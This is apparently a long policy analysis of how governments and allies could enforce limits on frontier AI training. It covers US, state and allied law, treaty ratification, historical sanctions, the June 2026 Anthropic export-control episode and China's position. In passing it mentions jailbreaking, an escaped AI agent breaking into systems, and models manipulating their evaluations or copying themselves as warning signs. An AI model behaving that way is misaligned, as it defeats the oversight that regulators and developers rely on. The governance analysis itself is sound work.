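President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the director of the National Security Agency leads the process for deciding which models qualify (Newsday, 2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but feared that the government could use this discretion against companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.

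The administration has kept the detailed framework secret. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish it. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller ones. The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing.

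Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI later limited a release at the government's request. An October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that companies now face licensing in practice. The description is fair in that a developer would be unwise to release a frontier model if the government objected. But ordinary licensing systems have published criteria and a right of appeal, and this one has neither. Other governments also cannot tell what standard an approved model has met.

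An executive order is a weak basis for an international commitment because the next president can revoke it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. An international cap would need this kind of reporting rule, but Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

California and New York have passed firmer rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and normally to report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. It explicitly covers risks from a company's internal use of its models, which the EU's AI Act does not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat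 violations in New York. Neither law lets an official stop a training run. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Two bills in Congress would go further. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a full year would cost at most about $91 million, which is small for a frontier company. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the ban would also criminalise today's AI. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

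The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes hearings and some legislation more likely. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses. A testing requirement that the companies themselves support is more likely to pass than a ban. Amodei, for example, wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block a release, according to Constantin's comparison of the company leaders' plans.

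### Britain, Canada and Japan

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced testing bodies in the world, but it depends on developers' cooperation. Ministers can block the takeover of a sensitive AI company under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, and prosecutors can charge hackers under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but both laws serve other purposes. The Computer Misuse Act requires proof that a person knowingly sought unauthorised access, so it is poorly suited to a break-in by an escaped AI agent. A new British law could apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London, regardless of who owned the chips they used.

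A Canadian bill introduced in 2022 would have created a stronger power, letting a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact AI system that created a serious risk of imminent harm, but it died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Provincial powers could also limit what a federal law can do. In a 1937 case about working hours, judges held that the federal government could sign treaties on matters under provincial control but could not put them into law by itself. The federal government would probably argue that frontier AI is a national concern and therefore a federal matter, and a company could challenge that.

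Japan's 2025 AI law allows the government to investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, which have a duty to cooperate but face no penalty if they refuse. Japanese companies often follow official guidance anyway, but a foreign developer with few staff in Tokyo has less reason to do so.

| Jurisdiction | What the law lets officials do | What depends on the company's consent | Express power to stop a training run? |
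|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Demand information and access; require safeguards; withdraw a model; fine | Code of Practice, informal talks | No |
| US federal government | Restrict exports of models and chips | Review for up to 30 days before release | No |
| California and New York | Fine companies that do not publish safety plans or report incidents | Nothing significant | No |
| Britain | Block takeovers; prosecute hacking | Testing by the AI Security Institute | No |
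| Canada | Review foreign investments for security risks | Testing and a 2023 code of conduct | No |
| Japan | Investigate and advise, without fines | Testing by its AI safety institute | No |

### Ratification in Washington and Brussels

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. That means 67 votes if all 100 attend, and no party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In 2012, a treaty on the rights of disabled people received 61 votes in favor and 38 against, five short of the required majority. It failed even though the treaty drew partly on American law and Bob Dole, a former Republican presidential candidate, came to the chamber to support it. An AI treaty that limited some of the country's most valuable companies would face much stronger opposition.

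A president can avoid the Senate vote with an executive agreement, but a successor can leave it just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The president also cannot create new fines for companies without Congress. Such an agreement could therefore rely only on existing powers, mainly export controls.

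The more promising route is an agreement that both houses of Congress approve as an ordinary law. Congress approved a five-year limit on American and Soviet missiles this way in 1972. The House can pass such a law by a simple majority, but the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. The same law could name a regulator and set penalties, which would complete the first two steps together.

The EU would find this harder because it shares power with 27 governments. It based the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, on its authority over the single market. That authority suits rules about selling models better than a ban on training a model that nobody intends to sell. If an AI treaty also covered security, which remains a national responsibility, every member country would probably have to ratify it. The EU's trade agreement with Canada also needed every member's ratification,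 and about ten had still not ratified it nine years after it was signed. Most of that agreement has nevertheless applied provisionally since 2017, and the commercial parts of an AI treaty could too.

### National security exemptions

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by governments or private contractors. A company that trained a model only for a defence ministry could therefore avoid rules that would apply if it sold the same model to a bank. The Act's *Recital 24* justifies the defence exclusion partly on the ground that the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the exception contradicts earlier rulings of the EU's court, so judges may narrow it.

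American law leaves a similar gap. States cannot regulate the federal government's own projects, so neither California nor New York could inspect a frontier model that the Pentagon built. Even the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception.

An AI treaty could cover state projects more directly than company law can. The government running such a project is itself bound by the treaty, so no regulator is needed to apply the treaty to the project. International law also does not let a government use its domestic law to excuse a breach. However, the treaty would have to name military and intelligence projects explicitly, and most governments would resist this.

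### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and eleven co-authors proposed a way to link these national laws in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Under jurisdictional certification, an international body would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify countries that adopted and enforced them, as confirmed by audits. Certified countries would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries AI chips. These restrictions would give governments a commercial reason to regulate their own developers. Because the body would certify countries rather than companies or models, foreign inspectors would need to see fewer of the developers' secrets.

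The scheme borrows from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well national authorities supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground an aircraft. Individual governments impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add routes to the United States. It has penalised even friendly countries, downgrading Israel from 2008 to 2012 and Mexico from 2021 to 2023.

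Thailand's case suggests that this pressure works, but slowly. After auditors found serious failings in 2015, Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand created a new regulator and began to recertify its carriers, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. The FAA restored the country's top rating only in 2025.

The other model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members evaluate one another's laws and put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". Many banks become more cautious about these countries, although the task force does not order them to leave. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund, estimates that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Türkiye, a NATO member, was on the list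 from 2021 to 2024 and tightened its supervision to get off it.

Grey-listing has changed laws more reliably than behaviour. The task force found in 2022 that 76% of countries had adequate rules on paper, up from 36% in 2012, but that many did not use them effectively. It has also been more lenient with the United States, its strongest member. In 2016 its evaluators gave the country the lowest possible rating for revealing who owns companies, but the task force has never grey-listed it. Congress passed an ownership-disclosure law in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. An AI certifier would probably also struggle to hold the United States to its standards.

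AI differs from aviation and banking in ways that weaken the penalty. International flights have to land at foreign airports, and international banks need partners abroad, but a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without any foreign customers. Customs officers also cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. The ban on chip sales looks more practical than the ban on imports because chips are easier to track. Aviation regulators can learn from a crash, but a certified country that missed one uncontrollable model might not get a second chance. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it leaves the security exemptions in place.

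No government has adopted jurisdictional certification. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, one of Trager's co-authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the panel of scientists that advises the EU on its AI Act, and the panel met in October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter that Pour Demain joined urges EU leaders to support it. Neither the panel nor the proposed board can certify a country.

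## Penalties between allies

An American company might train a model past an agreed cap with the US government's knowledge. National law would be little help, because the government that should have stopped the company let it go ahead. If inspectors reported the violation, the other allies would have to agree that the United States had broken the rule, and then choose a penalty they could bear to impose.

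### Who decides that an ally broke the rule

NATO and the G7 work by consensus, so an accused member with a vote can block a finding against it. If it has no vote, any other member can block the finding on its behalf. In the EU, all the other members must agree that a country has seriously breached the union's values before they can suspend its voting rights. When Hungary and Poland were both under scrutiny, each promised to protect the other. In December 2022 the EU instead froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding under a newer rule that needed only a weighted majority.

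The voting rule can greatly affect whether allies act on good evidence of a violation. As a rough estimate, if one of twelve allies is accused and each of the other eleven has a 90% chance of accepting the evidence, a unanimous vote would succeed only 31% of the time, while a two-thirds vote, which needs eight of the eleven, would succeed 98% of the time. This assumes that they decide independently. If Washington put pressure on all of them at once, a two-thirds vote could fail too.

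A majority may also agree that a member has broken the rules and then be unwilling to penalize it. In 2016 EU governments found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their budget deficits, but set both fines at zero.

Expert panels are harder to influence, but governments can refuse to adopt their findings or stop appointing the experts. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade case could block the panel's report. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed the rule, so a report stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This worked until the United States began to veto new appeal judges. Since December 2019 the appeal body has had too few members to hear cases, so a country that loses can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing.

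Finally, each government can judge for itself. Other governments can't block its decision, but they don't have to join in, and it may act on weak evidence or for its own commercial benefit.

An AI agreement could combine these procedures. A panel of experts would rule on the facts within, say, 30 days, and its finding would stand unless two-thirds of the member governments rejected it. Each government would then apply a penalty already written into the agreement. An accused government could still try to cut the panel's budget or block its appointments, so members would have to settle both in advance for several years at a time.

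### From publicity to sanctions

Western allies have penalised one another more often than their summit statements suggest.

| Penalty | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The Financial Action Task Force grey-listed Türkiye in 2021 | Türkiye tightened its supervision and left the list in 2024 |
| Loss of shared information | The United States cut back intelligence sharing with New Zealand in 1985 over its refusal to admit nuclear-armed ships | New Zealand kept its policy |
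| Loss of shared technology | The United States expelled Türkiye from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles | Türkiye kept the missiles |
| Withheld materials | Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour | South Korea developed other sources; Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023 |
| Import bans | The US Congress threatened Toshiba in 1987 and banned some imports in 1988 | Japan tightened its export law |
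| Sanctions | The United States sanctioned Türkiye's arms-buying agency in 2020 | Türkiye kept the missiles |

The heavier penalties did not work more reliably than the lighter ones. New Zealand and Türkiye had made public decisions about their own defence, and backing down would have been humiliating. But Japan did not want to defend what Toshiba's subsidiary had done.

For AI, publicity is the cheapest penalty to impose. Exclusion from shared testing is a poor penalty, because if the allies expelled American testers from their joint exercises, they would know less about American models when they most needed to know more. Loss of access to frontier models would hurt more, but the United States is currently almost the only country that can impose it. Chip restrictions, tariffs and financial sanctions are severe enough to change a government's calculations, but they all cost the country imposing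 them money.

### How Washington stopped South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began secret work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from the country. It planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. India's nuclear test in May 1974 led American officials to examine such purchases more closely, and by 1975 they were pressing South Korea to cancel this one.

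The United States held up the loans that South Korea wanted for its second nuclear power reactor. The American ambassador warned that the whole partnership was at risk. President Park Chung-hee could hardly ignore this, because about 40,000 American soldiers were defending his country against North Korea. Canada, which was selling South Korea another reactor, also applied pressure. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and gave up the French plant in January 1976. Some research continued in secret, but the country never built a bomb.

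Taiwan started work on nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964, using a Canadian research reactor that could produce plutonium. In 1976 and 1977 the United States threatened to end nuclear cooperation, and Taiwan promised to stop. Taiwan's nuclear power stations, which supplied about half of its electricity by the mid-1980s, needed American fuel. Taiwan nevertheless resumed some of the weapons work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States with details of the work. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor.

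The threats worked because both governments depended on the United States for their survival and were still years from having a bomb. American officials also made most of the threats in private, so the leaders could back down without a public defeat.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, combines statistics on which countries sought nuclear weapons with a new dataset of American sanctions and a study of Pakistan. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have mostly failed to stop programmes already under way, but countries that depended on the United States for trade or security have rarely started one. The best-known sanctions fell on isolated governments with little to lose, which makes the policy look less successful than it was. If Miller is right, an AI agreement should announce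 its penalties before anyone starts a forbidden project.

Pakistan's case also shows that a government may drop penalties when it needs an ally's help. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's nuclear work, then restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help there. Washington sanctioned Pakistan again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left.

These cases suggest that penalties can work when the United States imposes them on countries that depend on it, but they give much less reason to think that a group of smaller allies could restrain the United States.

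### CoCom and the submarine propellers

Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, at the start of the Cold War to keep military technology from communist countries. It eventually had 17 members, which were Japan, Australia and most of NATO. It had no treaty. Officials met in Paris, agreed on lists of restricted goods, and left each government to enforce them under its own law.

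CoCom's consensus rule favoured restraint once a product was on its list. A member that wanted to sell a listed product to the Soviet Union generally needed the agreement of all the others, so a single objection stopped the sale. An AI agreement could copy this by forbidding training above a cap unless every member approved an exception. However, CoCom had no procedure for punishing a member that let a forbidden sale through.

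Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape large ship propellers with great precision. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. The export papers falsely described the machines as simpler models. Precisely shaped propellers are quieter, and American officials said that Soviet submarines had become harder to detect as a result. The deal was worth about $17 million, and some officials estimated that regaining the advantage would cost billions.

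In December 1985 a Japanese trader who knew about the deal wrote to CoCom. The Japanese trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine but dropped the matter after the company denied everything. The ministry took the case seriously only after the United States produced more evidence. When the story became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 for a ban on all Toshiba products.

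Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The chairman and the president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned, and a Japanese court gave two Toshiba Machine employees suspended sentences. Japan then raised the maximum prison term for such exports from three years to five and hired more inspectors. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and tightened its own rules.

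Congress softened its penalty after American companies that relied on Toshiba parts lobbied against it. The final law, passed in August 1988, banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred their parent companies from most US government contracts. Norwegian police found that firms in several other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union similar machines, but those firms did not face penalties this severe.

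Two governments changed their laws, which was a good result, but this happened about five years after the first machines had shipped. It is also uncertain how much the machines helped, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. CoCom's rule gave the United States a clear standard to cite, but its leverage came from the American market.

Such penalties achieved little when the allies had not agreed on a rule. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain and France told their companies to honour their contracts. The United States blacklisted several of the companies, but lifted the sanctions in November.

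CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia. Members still set control lists by consensus, but each decides alone whether to allow a sale, and the others cannot veto it. Members report certain sales and refusals afterwards. This makes the arrangement useful for sharing information but weak at stopping a member that wants to sell.

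Russia can also block additions to the lists, so since its full invasion of Ukraine some allies have bypassed it by adopting similar national controls on items such as quantum computers. In 2024 the United States waived individual licences for exports of these items to countries whose controls matched its own. Governments that kept weak controls faced more paperwork. Willing allies could use the same kind of mild, automatic penalty in an AI agreement without waiting for everyone to agree.

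### The model withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. It offered the public Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed, was offered mainly to approved organisations. Amazon and other companies then warned the US government that users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards.

Officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred any foreign national from accessing either model without a licence, even inside the United States or as an Anthropic employee. A breach could have brought financial penalties. Anthropic could not separate its customers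 by nationality in time, so it cut off all of them that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic and the US administration disagreed about whether the danger justified the directive. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no specific reason. It also said that a demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department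 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The allies lost a defensive tool. Organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, including power, water and health networks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU negotiated for weeks and received an offer of access in early June, but lost it days later. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. When Britain asked for an exemption, Washington said there was "zero chance", as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*.

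The G7 summit in Evian opened three days after the directive. At dinner on the first evening, several delegations and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies. The leaders' joint statement promised closer cooperation on AI, though the G7 has no formal powers (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026).

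On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos for "certain trusted partners", which were more than 100 American institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported frustration among European officials and other allies, who did not know when they would get access. Washington also worried that Mythos had reached organisations too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

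Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

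So a government can stop the use of a frontier model within hours, without a new law or a court hearing. The directive worked partly because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. If Anthropic had published the weights, the directive would have come too late. It covered foreigners' access to the models, not training, so the same power would not necessarily stop a dangerous project staffed by Americans.

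The allies lost access without breaking any rule, which is worrying for an agreement between them because a penalty deters only if countries can reliably avoid it by complying. Suppose access to frontier models is worth $10 billion a year to Canada, and keeping to a limit costs it $6 billion. If only members that comply get access, Canada should comply. But if there is an even chance that Washington will cut Canada off whether or not it complies, the expected value of access from complying falls to $5 billion, which is less than the cost.

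A trusted-partners scheme could provide that reliability if it published its membership conditions, gave notice before suspending a member, allowed appeals to someone outside the Commerce Department, and cut off members only after a finding of breach. By contrast, Lutnick's June letter let him change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

Britain faced this again in September. Anthropic did not give the AI Security Institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, to test before release, although similar American bodies received it, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In October the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from such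 tests, according to newspaper reports that Butcher (2026) cites in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. An inspectorate that relied on such access could lose it just when it had unwelcome findings to report.

### What the other allies could withhold

A breach of the limits in the United States would matter most, but the US government also controls most of the heavy penalties, including cutting off access to the models, the chip designs and the dollar. It will not use them against itself, so the other allies have to work out what they could withhold instead.

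South Korea has the fastest-acting option. If SK Hynix and Samsung stopped delivering memory, Nvidia's production would fall steeply once its stocks ran out, and Micron, the main American supplier, could not quickly fill the gap. But the two Korean companies would lose some of their best customers, and South Korea still depends on American troops, as it did in 1975.

The Netherlands could refuse to supply lithography machines, and Japan could refuse to supply chemicals and other tools. This would mainly harm the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and would only indirectly affect the company that broke the rule. Machines already in the factories would keep working for some time, although they need spare parts and regular service. The most advanced machines from the Dutch manufacturer ASML contain a light source that its American subsidiary makes in San Diego, so the US government could stop ASML from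 building them for anyone.

Even if a company could get no new chips, it would still have its existing ones, and better algorithms would keep making those more useful. An embargo would therefore slow a forbidden project but probably not stop one that was nearly finished.

The EU can threaten to close its market. Doing so would immediately cost American companies money, but it would also deprive European businesses of the best models. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law in force since the end of 2023, allows retaliation against a country that uses economic pressure to change EU policy. The measures include tariffs and limits on services and public contracts, and a weighted majority of governments can approve them. In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his claim to Greenland, and Macron called for the EU to use the law. Trump withdrew the threat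 within days. The prospect of retaliation may have helped, but share prices had also fallen and NATO's secretary general had offered talks. The law is aimed at coercion, so the EU could not easily use it merely because an American company had trained too large a model.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects that even a cooperative effort by other allies could lead Washington to impose new licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts or tariffs on semiconductors, or to apply pressure through military ties. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI for robots, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, all under American jurisdiction. The Brookings paper concludes that allies should not use their position in the supply chain as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It favours treating mutual dependence as a reason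 for restraint on all sides.

That advice is sensible for ordinary disputes but less convincing for an enforceable limit, because a supplier that has promised never to withhold anything has no penalty to impose. As a compromise, the agreement could allow a narrow suspension, such as a halt to new memory deliveries to one company that a panel had found in breach. Washington would still object to the suspension, but it would have agreed to the provision in advance.

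It would be reckless for one ally to act alone. The Netherlands would probably back down if retaliation cost it $20 billion, but ten allies that had agreed in advance to share that loss would pay an average of $2 billion each. The United States would try to split them by offering one or two a separate deal. In June, Britain asked for its own exemption within days, without the United States having to offer much.

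### Plans for acting together

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and co-authors, proposes an agreement among middle powers that would start without the United States or China. Middle powers are countries with substantial economic or military strength that cannot match either superpower. Members would ban the development of superintelligence at home, check one another's compliance and restrict trade with countries that stayed out. As more countries joined, the restrictions would do more economic harm to outsiders, until even a superpower would be better off joining.

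The plan takes account of the central difficulty, since it does not rely on Washington's consent at the start. It is weakest in its first few years, when the coalition would be small and could do little harm to the United States, which could do great harm to each member. Governments would have to join before the coalition was strong enough to protect them, and would be risking their main alliance over a danger that many of their voters still doubt. The plan would become more realistic after a serious accident, or if Washington cut off its allies again for longer than 18 days.

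Brookings proposes a slower, less hostile approach in which Japan, South Korea and European countries would pool compute, industrial data and public purchasing. They would compete in sectors where buyers care who controls a system, such as hospitals, railways and power grids. Members would receive access to shared facilities in proportion to their contributions, and a supermajority would approve major spending so that no country could dominate or block decisions. A member that stopped contributing would lose its access, which would be a usable penalty that Washington would not control.

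Funding is far short of the several hundred billion dollars that the analysis estimates a credible effort needs over several years. The EU's tender for large AI data centres, which opened in July, offers up to €10 billion in public funding, while five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. The first of the European sites should open around mid-2028. Members of such a coalition would find it easier to support a penalty if they could survive a cut-off, but the coalition would not restrain a frontier company directly.

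Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, likewise favours small partnerships built on complementary strengths over national independence. Small groups can agree quickly, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together would cover much of the supply chain. The United States is already organising many of the same countries through Pax Silica, its programme for securing AI supply chains. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reported 24 members in June and plans to speed their shipments through Panama. Such benefits could reward compliance with a safety rule, though the programme's declaration favours growth over strict regulation.

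Britain has offered to bring the different groups together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argued that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reported that Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" for the agreement he hopes to reach through the G20. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reported that his proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

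In December, Krasodomski (2026) agreed in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could lead on guardrails through the G20, but added that it needs the United States and China on board. The two Chatham House articles point to different strategies. A coalition of middle powers can set firm rules because it leaves out the countries most likely to object, but this also leaves out most frontier companies. The G20 includes both superpowers but works by consensus, so either could remove a penalty from the text. In *Britain's chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, Rogers (2026) doubts that even the consensus will hold, since the United States boycotted the 2025 summit and tends to resort to tariffs when others refuse its demands.

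Britain could pursue a broad G20 text on reporting incidents and also form a smaller group that agrees on penalties. Its position would be stronger if it had AI limits of its own to enforce. The government plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order spares British companies rules that others might not follow, but it means Burnham will be asking other governments to accept limits that Britain cannot yet impose on Google DeepMind in London.

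## China and other countries outside the agreement

If the allies agreed to cap training runs, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot could still train whatever they liked, and so could any company that moved to a country outside the agreement. Probably the most common argument in Washington against binding limits is that China will take the lead if the allies hold back. The argument works only if China is close behind, able to continue without foreign chips and unwilling to hold back in return. It also requires that an American lead make people safer.

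### How close China is

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Mahmood's estimate of six to twelve months is similar. Epoch AI could compare only released models. The gap between unreleased ones may well be larger, since American companies have more compute for internal projects.

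A seven-month lead over China leaves room for some restraint, but not much. Amodei's proposal would have companies wait up to 90 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next. If each wait delayed a company by the full 90 days, two would use up about six months of the lead and a third would put China ahead. Anthropic could repeat its self-imposed 14-day wait fifteen times within the same seven months.

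This assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace if American ones slowed down, which is doubtful because they learn partly from American models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If American companies released new models more slowly, or guarded them better, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Nobody knows how much this would slow them, and they also do a good deal of original research.

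### How far China depends on foreign chips

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's AI chips, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it uses older ones that need more steps and waste more silicon. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips, whereas Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year.

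Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by smuggling and renting chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median would be enough for 14 clusters of 10,000 chips.

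Renting matters at least as much to some companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

The allies could slow down a little and still stay ahead, as long as they kept AI chips scarce in countries outside the agreement. This would not work indefinitely, because Huawei has announced new AI chips for every year through 2028 and algorithms keep improving.

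### Whether China would race or reciprocate

China's president has publicly supported AI safeguards more than America's has. Xi Jinping called for them at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), and each repeated his position in November (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate.

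Xi gives up little by making such statements. A country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader, but may still reject a freeze that would keep it in second place. China has refused three-way nuclear cuts with the United States and Russia for much the same reason. Beijing also wants AI in use throughout the economy by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown.

China could probably enforce a limit at home faster than the United States. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. Officials use the assessment mainly to control political content, but they already have the staff and legal powers to hold back a release. In September 2025, Chinese officials listed loss of control over AI among the risks in a national AI safety framework.

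Wagman suggests a narrower bargain. She thinks neither government would gain from losing control of a model that can copy itself, build its successor or help someone make a biological weapon. They could therefore agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models manipulating their evaluations, or an unusual jump in compute use. If the signs appeared, specified development work would slow or pause. This is more plausible than a permanent speed limit, though most of the signs are visible only from inside a company.

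The allies could test whether China would reciprocate without risking their lead. They could keep to a cap for as long as no country outside the agreement exceeded it, as the naval powers did with their escalator clause in 1936. If China raced, the allies would lose a few months. It would be difficult to prove that China had exceeded the cap, and the best evidence would come from American intelligence agencies, whose government might want an excuse to leave the agreement.

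### Whether a lead buys safety

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. American companies have started to do so, with OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delays in November, but these used up weeks of the lead. A lead also doesn't protect anyone from the leader's own models. The break-ins that companies and governments disclosed during the summer all involved American models, and some of the victims were abroad. Chinese companies may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

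Still, if the main danger is a government using AI to dominate others, it matters who develops advanced AI first. Suppose racing raises the chance of a catastrophic accident by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of Chinese domination by 10. Racing is then worthwhile to anyone who thinks domination would be more than half as bad as the accident. Someone who expects the accident to kill everyone will disagree, and measuring Chinese models cannot resolve that disagreement.

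The objection is strongest against a long pause by the allies alone. Their existing lead is long enough to allow testing before release or a wait of a few weeks, so the objection is weak against those measures.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

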